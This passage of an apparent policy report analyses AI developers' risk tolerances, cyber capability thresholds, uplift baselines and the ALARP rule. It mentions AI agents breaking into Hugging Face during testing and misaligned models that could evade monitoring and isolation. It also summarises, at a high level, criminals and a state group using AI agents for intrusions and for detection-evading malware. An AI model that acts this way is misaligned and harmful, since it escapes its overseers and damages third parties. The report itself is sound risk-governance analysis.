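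Adding the parts is a cautious way to check the total, since the chance that at least one of several harms occurs can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Combining harms measured in different units is harder. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in economic damage and biological risks in casualties. To share one budget between them, the developer has to decide how much economic damage is as bad as a death. Otherwise it needs a separate tolerance for each kind of harm and can't trade one against another.

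The budget metaphor also obscures the fact that the developer decides which capabilities are worth the risk, while most of the losses from a cyberattack would fall on other people. Campos and colleagues argue that, in principle, regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, which they describe as common practice in other high-risk industries.

### Before, during and after training

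The developer can do most of this work before the final training run, including setting the risk tolerance, building the risk model, setting both kinds of threshold and preparing the safeguards. It can also predict which thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size or training compute and its performance. Campos and colleagues point out that strong security for model weights takes a long time to put in place, so a developer that waits for the test results may have to leave a finished model unused for months.

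Forecasts can be wrong, as AISI's was when it expected no publicly available model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, so the developer still has to measure the model's capabilities during training. It also needs open-ended red-teaming to look for dangers that the risk model left out. If testers find a new route to harm, the developer revises the risk model and any thresholds that depend on it.

The halt rule applies to development as well as release, because an unreleased model can cause harm. For instance, someone may steal it, or it may escape its developer's control during training.

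After release, the developer continues to measure capabilities and safeguards, and it now also has records of how people use the model. Campos and colleagues suggest basing some indicator thresholds on real incidents, in case the original risk model was too optimistic. For example, if cyberattacks involving language models passed a given level, the developer would have to add safeguards regardless of its benchmark results.

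Under this proposal, the developer would keep a risk register, a continuously updated document with an entry for every risk. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the level of risk with and without safeguards. It also lists which indicator levels require which control levels, and how much risk should remain at each.

### How far company policies follow the scheme

SaferAI has also scored companies against its own scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers twelve published policies and uses 65 weighted criteria taken from the framework of Campos and colleagues. All six authors worked at SaferAI, and three of them (Campos, Papadatos and Murray) had co-written the framework. SaferAI also runs a public rating system based on the framework, as *Towards quantitative AI risk management* explains. It helped write the policy of G42, the company that came third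 in the scoring.

A low score means that a policy differs from SaferAI's idea of good risk management, so critics of that idea needn't accept the ranking. But readers can check the judgements, because the study gives a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores.

For each criterion, a policy could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the practice, to 100%. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The researchers looked only at the policies, not at what companies do in practice. They also checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was good, so a company could score well for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

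Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. For the part of the study that covers tolerances, indicators and their pairing, the median was 17% and OpenAI led with 28%. The main results for that part are:

| Element of the scheme | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance stated as probability and severity | 10% (Meta, OpenAI, Magic) | No company gave an acceptable probability of harm |
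| Required containment, in words | 90% (G42) | Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
| Required deployment safeguards, in words | 75% (OpenAI) | Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| Required deployment safeguards, in numbers | 10% | No company scored higher |
| Required assurance | 50% (OpenAI) | Eight companies 0% |
| Evidence that the pairs keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | OpenAI and Meta 25%, six companies 10% or less |
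| Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) | Eight companies 25% or less |

Companies followed the scheme most closely in describing safeguards and least closely in setting the numbers it requires. Several specified only the severity of harm, which is half of a risk tolerance. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company stated what probability of such an event it would accept, so the condition R(k, c) ≤ T has no value for T.

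A company that copied every competitor's best practice would score only 39% in this part of the study, compared with 75% for governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* plausibly suggests that the gap exists because companies can borrow risk committees and audits from banks and airlines, but methods for linking a model's capabilities to an amount of harm may not exist yet.

Some policies had become less precise. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, which version 3.0 (September 2025) merged into a single definition. xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released a month before the final policy, had already exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Neither company gave a clear justification, though companies may have good reasons for such changes.

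The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, separately compared eight companies in late 2025, without scoring them numerically. It found matching risk and control indicators at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly stated in words. Anthropic's pairs covered weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research but not cyberattacks. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework.

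The two assessments of Meta differ over what counts as an indicator. SaferAI gave the company 75% for its containment requirements, partly because Meta lets only a few experts access its most dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute found no control indicators in Meta's policy. The policy names a measure for each level of danger, which is different from setting a standard for how well that measure must work.

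xAI's policy raises a similar problem. It requires that the model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute lists this figure as a risk threshold, but it measures how often the model refuses, which makes it closer to a control indicator. On that reading, xAI had a numerical deployment requirement of the kind that SaferAI's study found at no company. The policy didn't connect the figure to any level of capability, however, so xAI had only half of a pair.

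The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a score sheet from July 2025, isn't independent evidence for these results, because its criteria match SaferAI's down to the numbering. Even so, scores on the same criterion can vary widely. The July sheet gave Anthropic and OpenAI 90% each for defining risk thresholds in words, and SaferAI's later study gave them 50% each. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean very little.

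### Assessments in 2026

SaferAI's scores don't cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which appeared in February 2026. A newer assessment does. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Their grades for safety frameworks were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
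| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

These grades use the same four headings as SaferAI's, but different people did the grading. The letters can't be converted into SaferAI's percentages, and each grade covers a company's whole framework, not just the pairing.

In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised the industry for lacking measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for safeguards. It recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

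The last step of the scheme, the halt, has become weaker since SaferAI's study. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Earlier policies already contained a milder form of this condition. Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

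The argument for such clauses is serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The public would then face much of the risk anyway, from a less careful developer. But such a clause replaces a limit on total risk with a limit on how much one company adds to it. If several companies each add a little, the total can exceed any tolerance without any of them breaking its own rules.

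## When help with cyberattacks counts as unacceptable

An indicator threshold for cyberattacks needs a description of the dangerous capability. If the description is that the model "substantially helps malicious users conduct cyberattacks", two competent testers could disagree about whether the same model fits it. The phrase doesn't specify who the attackers are, which parts of an attack the model helps with, how well the targets defend themselves, how much help is substantial, or what the attackers could have done without the model.

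### Five choices in one phrase

A model can greatly help a beginner while barely helping an expert. For example, if the uncertain estimates from RAND's trial were right, the models it tested would exceed a 10-point uplift threshold for novices but fall well short of it for technical participants. A state team already has people who can do what beginners find hard, so it gains mainly from help with work its own experts find slow or impossible, such as discovering new flaws in well-protected software.

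The effect of helping with one step of an attack depends on which step it is. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this to 6%, and one that raises every step to 80% raises it to 33%. Now suppose the attacker has a 90% chance at four steps and only a 5% chance at the fifth. The attack still succeeds about 3% of the time, but a model that makes the hard step certain raises this to 66%. In its guidance on cyber threats, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for such bottlenecks and to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely impact.

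Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the choice of target. Based on AISI's findings in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold set for weakly defended targets, but nobody had shown that it could cross one set for hardened targets.

"Substantially" also needs a unit. A rise from 3% to 6% can be described as a doubling or as an increase of three percentage points, and the doubling sounds far more alarming. A model may also make attacks cheaper or faster without making any one attempt more likely to succeed.

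### The companies' definitions

METR and Jackson and colleagues collected the companies' definitions around the turn of 2026. The table sets out the wording at that time.

| Threshold | Attacker | What the model does | Target | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Not specified | Automates whole attacks, or finds and exploits useful flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks |
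| OpenAI Critical | Not specified | Develops working zero-day exploits, or plans and executes novel attacks | Hardened | Needs no human intervention, or only a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Helps with high-impact attacks | Not specified | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon Critical | Moderately skilled | Helps discover new, high-value flaws and automate exploits | Not specified | "Material" uplift over public research and tools |
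| Microsoft High | Low to medium skill | Helps with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | "Meaningful" uplift |
| Microsoft Critical | Low-skilled, or expert with ample resources | Helps novices exploit major flaws, or lets experts use novel strategies | Hardened, for experts | "Meaningful" uplift, for novices |
| Meta outcome 1 | Not specified | Automates whole attacks | Fully patched company network | Much cheaper than black-market services, or fast |
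| Meta outcome 2 | Not specified | Finds and exploits zero-days | Popular, well-protected software | Finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Meta outcome 3 | Not specified | Runs entire scams | Individuals or companies | Much cheaper than black-market services |

Google DeepMind's definition is the least specific. Jackson and colleagues classed it as concerning highly skilled attackers, although its one sentence doesn't mention an attacker. Amazon's definition is narrower than it looks because it covers only new vulnerabilities. Read literally, it would exclude a model that broke into hundreds of companies with stolen passwords and well-known flaws.

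Meta starts from an outcome, then lists the abilities a model would need to bring it about. For the takeover of a fully patched company network, the listed ability is reliably solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. These challenges test skills in isolation, so a model could solve them long before it could take over a network. Success on them is therefore a useful early warning but weak evidence that the takeover is possible.

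The start-up Magic set the most quantitative threshold. A model reaches it if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold. A model also reaches it if it gives a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing, a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, though Magic doesn't put a number on that chance.

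Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, had no cyber threshold. Anthropic listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as something to investigate. It said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, partly because defenders might use the same abilities, which could make stricter safeguards unnecessary. According to Jackson and colleagues, a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out risk tiers for cyber offences and suggests that novelty, persistence and the extent of automation should matter. xAI also had no cyber threshold. It relied on refusals, on the grounds that outside testers had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional.

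Several of these documents have since changed. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, added a new type of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in certain domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, described this as an improvement but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy quoted above with version 3.

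OpenAI's two levels come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A 2023 beta suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but the second version has no such figure. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. The company was evidently still using the second version's definition of Critical in November, because The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains a new rating in matching terms.

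OpenAI also has a second set of three cyber tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition, and Tier 2 repeats most of the High definition but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". The High definition does not specify the attacker, whereas anyone applying Tier 2 has to decide whether a lone criminal counts as a small organization.

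### Help for people and attacks by the model itself

Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind define their thresholds mainly by uplift, while OpenAI's levels and Meta's first two outcomes mostly describe what the model can do by itself. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants, but a cyber range is enough to test what the model can do alone.

If a model can carry out a whole attack from a one-sentence instruction, almost anyone who can use it gains a great deal. RAND's retest with Claude Code suggested this. But a model that needs constant supervision can also provide large uplift, for example by making a skilled team several times faster.

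*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI's High level refers to "automating" attacks, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The objection is fair if the definition requires automation. However, the definition covers models that remove bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, so automation could be only an example. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which reading it uses.

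According to the same critique, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes when a company provides the model through its own servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse, and the company could then withdraw the model. That is a reason to accept a looser threshold for hosted models, but only if the company detects misuse in time. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

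Thresholds based only on uplift also miss attacks that nobody requested. During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No malicious user was involved, so the company had no one's uplift to measure. A threshold on the model's own abilities covers this case. OpenAI's High level requires protection against misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, before large-scale use inside the company. One stated concern is that such a model could get past the company's monitoring and isolation.

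### Compared with what?

The size of a model's uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a developer can compare each model with a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2023, or with whatever is available when the model comes out.

The second option has a serious flaw. In a hypothetical example, attackers without AI succeed in 5% of attempts, and developers must add safeguards to any model that provides more than 10 percentage points of uplift. Developers then release five models in turn, each slightly better than the last.

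| Model | Attackers' success rate | Uplift over the previous model | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Second | 21% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Third | 29% | 8 points | 24 points |
| Fourth | 37% | 8 points | 32 points |
| Fifth | 45% | 8 points | 40 points |

Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, yet attackers end up succeeding nine times as often as they did without AI. The second model already exceeds the threshold when the comparison is with a world without AI. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize most company frameworks because comparing new models with earlier AI may lead developers to treat a growing potential for harm as acceptable progress.

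A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Suppose a sixth developer builds a model that also gives attackers a 45% success rate. Its uplift over no AI is 40 percentage points, so the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If criminals can already download the fifth model for free, withholding the sixth prevents no attacks and deprives defenders of a useful tool. A standard with no baseline would be stricter still. For example, a ban on any model that can exploit published flaws would cover models that do no more than existing hacking software. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a fixed baseline does not reflect those changes.

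Comparing a model with what is already available makes sense only if attackers can use the alternative. They can run an open-weight model as they like, but another developer's hosted model may refuse their requests, and that developer may close their accounts. Microsoft uses currently available tools and information, including open-weight models, as its baseline. Meta asks whether an outcome is "net new" compared with existing tools, including other frontier models. If Meta counts another developer's well-guarded model as something attackers already have, it will underestimate what its own release adds.

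Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing a model before safeguards. OpenAI's baseline is less clear. It tracks a type of risk only if the outcome would be impossible without frontier AI, and gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of what to compare against. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons includes the 2021 baseline, but its High threshold for cyberattacks refers only to "existing bottlenecks", with no date. Earlier AI models may have removed a 2021 bottleneck by 2026. If OpenAI means bottlenecks that exist at present, a new model can't count as having removed that one.

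A developer could measure uplift against both today's tools and those available on a fixed date. The first comparison shows what releasing one more model would change, and the second shows how much the total risk has changed since that date. The Frontier Model Forum considers the choice of baseline an open question.

### Four cases

The table below applies several of the definitions to a phishing email, a tool for security professionals and two real attacks. OpenAI itself rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and the other verdicts are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

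| Threshold | Better phishing email | GPT-6 Cyber | Extortion of 17 organisations | GTG-1002 espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | No | Yes | Arguable | Probably |
| OpenAI Critical | No | Yes | No | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind | Only through huge volume | Depends on access | Only if many criminals repeat it | Depends on how espionage counts |
| Amazon Critical | No | Probably | No | Not shown |
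| Microsoft High | No | Probably | Probably | No, attackers too skilled |
| Microsoft Critical | No | Probably | Arguable | Arguable |
| Meta outcome 1 | No | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

A model might help someone write a better phishing email, a message that tricks the recipient, usually into revealing a password or opening a malicious file. Writing the message is only one step in an attack, and people did it long before AI. Meta's outcome 3 is the closest match, but it applies only if the model runs the entire scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money.

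Small improvements to phishing emails can still matter when attackers send many of them. If better wording raised the response rate from 1% to 1.5%, a million emails would deceive 5,000 more people. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm could in principle include those victims, while most of the other definitions would not count them. Jackson and colleagues think companies focus too much on new and spectacular threats, and they chose phishing to demonstrate their method.

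Penetration testers break into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. An assistant that explained scan results and ran published exploits for them would probably meet none of the definitions in the table. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026, is much more capable. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. 588 of the flaws were previously unknown.

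OpenAI built the model for defenders but still rated it Critical. The rating makes sense because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, whoever uses it. The user's intentions matter later, when the developer chooses safeguards such as restricted access. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes an "enabling capability threshold" from a threshold for acceptable deployment. Meta's risk levels, for example, depend partly on whether a model will be closed, available to a limited group or open to download. An assistant could therefore be acceptable for vetted professionals but unacceptable as an open-weight model.

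In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations within a month and extort them. Jackson and colleagues, summarising an investigation by Anthropic, report that the agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, collected passwords and wrote malware designed to avoid detection. It also drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The criminal gave it operating preferences and a cover story, and remained heavily involved in directing the work.

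Microsoft's High level fits the attack best because it covers meaningful help for low-skilled attackers, although someone would have to decide whether extortion is "highly disruptive". OpenAI's High level fits if an unskilled person's attacks on 17 organisations in a month show that a bottleneck has been removed. It is harder to apply if "end-to-end" automation means no human direction, or if the targets had weak defences. Amazon's threshold doesn't fit because the account includes no newly discovered flaws. Under OpenAI's newer scheme, the attack could fall into the lowest tier, whose examples include "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations".

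The damage was also small by the standards of these policies. Even if every victim had received and paid the largest demand, the payments would have totaled $8.5 million, not counting the victims' other losses. At that amount, it would take about 59 campaigns to reach the $500 million in SaferAI's example, and well over a thousand to reach the tens of billions of dollars that the Frontier Model Forum associates with catastrophic risk. But if a model lets one unskilled criminal run such a campaign, it may let thousands do so, and a threshold applied to each attack separately will not account for the combined harm.

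In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI to spy on targets including technology companies and government agencies. As Jackson and colleagues describe the findings, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, including finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and extracting data, with little human oversight.

The case falls outside Microsoft's High level because the attackers were more skilled than the low- and medium-skilled attackers that level covers. It could still meet Microsoft's higher Critical level, which includes help for well-resourced experts, if the strategy was novel and the targets were hardened. Whether it meets OpenAI's High level depends mainly on whether an operation counts as automated "end-to-end" when humans did 10–20% of it. The account doesn't establish that the case met OpenAI's Critical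 level, which requires the model to work without human intervention or from a high-level goal alone.

If the percentages applied to all the labour and the AI cost almost nothing, humans would do 10–20% of the work they did before, so the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. This rough estimate of the productivity gain is far above the doubling in OpenAI's 2023 beta, but it matches Magic's tenfold standard only at the top of the range. It may be too high, because the percentages measure shares of operations rather than labour, and the humans may have kept the hardest decisions.

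Both accounts come from Anthropic's own investigations, and neither has a control group. They are good evidence that attackers have used AI for most stages of real intrusions, but they can't show how much the same people would have achieved without it, which an uplift threshold requires.

### Why the wording stays vague

Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for using words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them. This lets a company reinterpret the threshold each time a model approaches it, without changing the policy's wording. They also find that many definitions don't make clear what testers should assess. If the threshold is the ability to attack hardened targets, for instance, the result may depend on whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A company that tests without expert attackers could underestimate the risk.

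The researchers also object that companies treat a threshold as a strict cut-off, considering models on one side risky and models on the other safe. A decision to release a model does need a cut-off somewhere. Their stronger criticism is that the cut-off isn't based on a probability of harm, which new evidence could raise or lower. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain factors by probabilities. Analysts could combine test results, crime data and expert opinion in one network, then update the estimated risk when any of them changed.

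The researchers' complaint about spectacular threats has become less convincing in one respect. In January 2026, they described the complete takeover of a fully patched, well-protected network as a low-probability event. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, although under easier conditions than a real attack, so companies had reason to plan for such attacks early. The researchers' broader point still holds, because a company watching for a network takeover can miss that ordinary fraud has become much cheaper.

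The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons for the wording. Its members include the companies whose thresholds it explains, so this is largely the industry's own defence. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past component failures, but AI developers have little comparable history and rely more on expert judgement. They also have to describe capabilities that don't exist yet, many of which have valuable uses. Microsoft similarly says its qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

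People outside the industry have also found the line difficult to draw. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss which AI risks should never be permitted. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* lists help with planning and executing cyberattacks among the unacceptable risks they raised. But the cyber red lines it records concern hidden communication between AI systems and access to sensitive data, and don't specify how much help with an attack would be too much.

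Lack of data is a good reason for not giving a precise probability of harm, but it doesn't explain why a definition omits the attacker, the target or the date of the baseline, which a company can choose without data. Companies have also set some numbers, including Magic's tenfold reduction in cost and Meta's month of expert work. OpenAI's 2023 beta used a doubling of productivity, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why the company removed it.

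## Who sets the acceptable level, and on what grounds

Magic chose a tenfold fall in attackers' costs as its cyber threshold, but it could just as easily have chosen fivefold. To defend its choice, the company would have to state how much harm it is willing to risk, and why. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines whether anyone should state such a limit. The paper's "risk threshold" is what this report calls a risk tolerance.

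### The argument for an explicit tolerance

The case for stating a tolerance, which draws mainly on their paper, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who releases a capable model accepts some risk.
2. A limit that nobody has stated is still a limit.
3. A company that sets its limit after seeing the risk estimate will be tempted to set it where the model passes.
4. The company should therefore state its limit in advance.

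A developer can reduce the risk from a model to zero only by not building it, so building one means accepting some risk. The usual objection is that developers shouldn't be responsible for every use of a general-purpose technology, just as a power company doesn't need a tolerance for burglaries committed with electric drills. Koessler and colleagues consider this a valid concern, but point out that under existing law, causing a harm isn't enough to make someone liable for it. Regulators would have to specify which effects count. A limit is easiest to justify where a single event could do large-scale harm and no other company stands between the developer and the victim. An attack run through a developer's own chatbot fits that description better than one run through another firm's security product.

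A company that releases a model without stating a risk limit still accepts some risk, but the release doesn't show the most it would accept. If the model has a 2% yearly chance of enabling a major attack, the company has accepted 2%, but it might also have accepted 5%, and it may not know that the figure was 2%. Without a common unit for measuring risk, it may also tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biology without having decided to.

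The objection to writing the limit down is that people disagree about the values behind it, such as how much a life is worth or how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks leaving the limit unwritten avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that people would agree on a number once they saw one.

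**Setting a limit after estimating the risk invites motivated reasoning.** Suppose that a week before launch, staff estimate a 1.5% yearly chance of a major attack. If the company has no limit, they can find reasons to call 1.5% acceptable. If it had already set a yearly limit of 1%, they couldn't do that, but they could revisit the estimate and decide that it should be 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues concede that a fixed limit strengthens the incentive to report low risk, and that uncertain estimates make this easy.

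They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use more outside assessors and give each only one step to estimate. For cyberattacks, one group could estimate how many criminals would try to misuse the model, another how often they would get past the safeguards, and another how much damage would follow. No group would then know which answer would produce a passing total, but whoever chose the steps would still have considerable influence over the result.

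The limit should be stated in advance. The strongest objection to this is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. If honest estimates for the same model range from 0.1% to 10% a year, nobody can use a 1% tolerance to decide whether to release it. Better estimates would also require knowledge that is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in national infrastructure. Koessler and colleagues regard unreliable estimates as the main limitation of explicit tolerances.

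Another advantage of a tolerance is that regulators don't have to prescribe particular safeguards that may soon be out of date. The company can choose any measures that bring the risk down far enough. But the regulator then has to judge whether the company's estimate of the risk is sound, and may need to produce its own.

### A limit that informs the decision

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that a company use its risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when it makes decisions about a model. In setting them, the company would also consider expert judgement and engineering principles, such as having more than one layer of protection. It might keep a threshold that is estimated to allow more risk than it tolerates, either because the capability is very useful or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

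The tolerance can also directly influence a release decision without dictating it. If the estimated risk exceeded the tolerance, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. It might also have to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators. As risk estimates improve, the tolerance could have more influence on the decision.

This is looser than the scheme of Campos and colleagues, in which a developer that can't keep residual risk within the tolerance must stop. It suits the current evidence better, but it loses some of the protection that explicit tolerances were meant to provide. A company that may exceed its limit whenever the benefits seem large enough faces the same temptation as a company with no limit. Notifying a regulator would help, since the company would at least have to explain the exception to someone who doesn't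 profit from it.

An explicit tolerance wouldn't always make the rules stricter. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely that harm was. A threshold chosen that way can be too restrictive, for example if criminals have no access to the model or defenders have already prepared for the attack.

### Where a number could come from

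Regulators in other industries have set acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving, by copying each other's limits, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, which is why many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

Industries and countries agree much less on the acceptable risk of large accidents. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Someone looking for a precedent for cyberattacks could therefore defend figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

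The acceptable level also depends on which harms it covers. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. By the same logic, a tolerance for attacks on hospitals alone should be stricter than a tolerance for all cyberattacks.

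Koessler and colleagues think a systematic comparison of costs and benefits, though difficult, may be necessary because AI may bring benefits unlike those of any other industry. The comparison involves three trade-offs.

### Harm against benefit

In cybersecurity, the same skill is often both useful and dangerous. A model that finds a flaw in a web server helps the owner fix it and an attacker exploit it, so the effect on security depends on who acts first.

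Whether releasing a model makes people safer can depend on how quickly defenders fix flaws, which tests of the model cannot measure. In an invented example, attackers exploit 100 serious flaws a year, and a new model, available to everyone, uncovers another 60 they could exploit. If defenders use the model to fix 80 of the 160 in time, attackers are left with 80, and the release has made everyone safer. If organisations are slow to install updates and fix only 40 in time, attackers are left with 120, and the release has done harm.

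In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, suggest that the balance between attack and defence is more favourable to defenders in cyber than in biology, because a software patch is usually cheaper and quicker than a physical defence against a biological weapon. They would therefore draw a firm line earlier for weapons of mass destruction and take a more adaptive approach to cyberattacks. But they also mention a growing number of predictions that more complex models will favour attackers.

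The benefit is hard to measure. Maritime regulators studied aviation, an industry with good statistics, to work out how much benefit must accompany each expected death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for a security model. When a model helps a bank avoid a break-in by finding the flaw first, most of the gain goes to the bank and its customers, and the developer earns only the price of the tokens.

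Researchers also disagree about when benefits should count. Koessler and colleagues would always consider them when setting a limit. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and would weigh benefits only for risks below that level. The two positions are closer than they look, because someone still has to decide which risks are intolerable, and that is hard to decide for hacking skills without asking what defenders would lose.

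### The cost of safeguards

A tolerance can leave a company with no incentive to reduce risk that is already below the limit. If the limit is 1% a year and the estimated risk is 0.8%, the company has no reason to pay for even a cheap measure that would halve the risk.

Many industries require operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Operators typically satisfy it once the cost of any further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Regulators often set two risk limits, as in British nuclear safety, and apply ALARP to the risks between them.

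Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer faces a 0.8% yearly chance of an attack that would cause $500 million in damage, and can add three safeguards in turn. The yearly benefit of each safeguard is how much it lowers that probability, multiplied by $500 million.

| Safeguard | Yearly chance of attack | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Required under ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
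| Identity checks for security work | Falls from 0.8% to 0.3% | $2.5 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Human review of suspicious sessions | Falls from 0.3% to 0.2% | $0.5 million | $1 million | Probably |
| Human review of every session | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | $0.5 million | $50 million | No |

The second safeguard costs twice what it saves, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP probably still requires it, because twice the benefit is hardly a grossly disproportionate cost. The rule favours safety, but it doesn't specify where between two and a hundred times the benefit a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Critics have called the rule vague, and some think it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

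Safeguards against cyberattack assistance cost money, and they can also hinder defence. A filter that refuses requests for exploit code also refuses penetration testers, and if flaws go undiscovered as a result, it may increase the risk it was meant to reduce. This favours safeguards that distinguish between users over those that block a topic for everyone. Giving vetted defenders wider access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, hinders defence less than refusing everyone, provided that the vetting works.

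### The treatment of uncertainty

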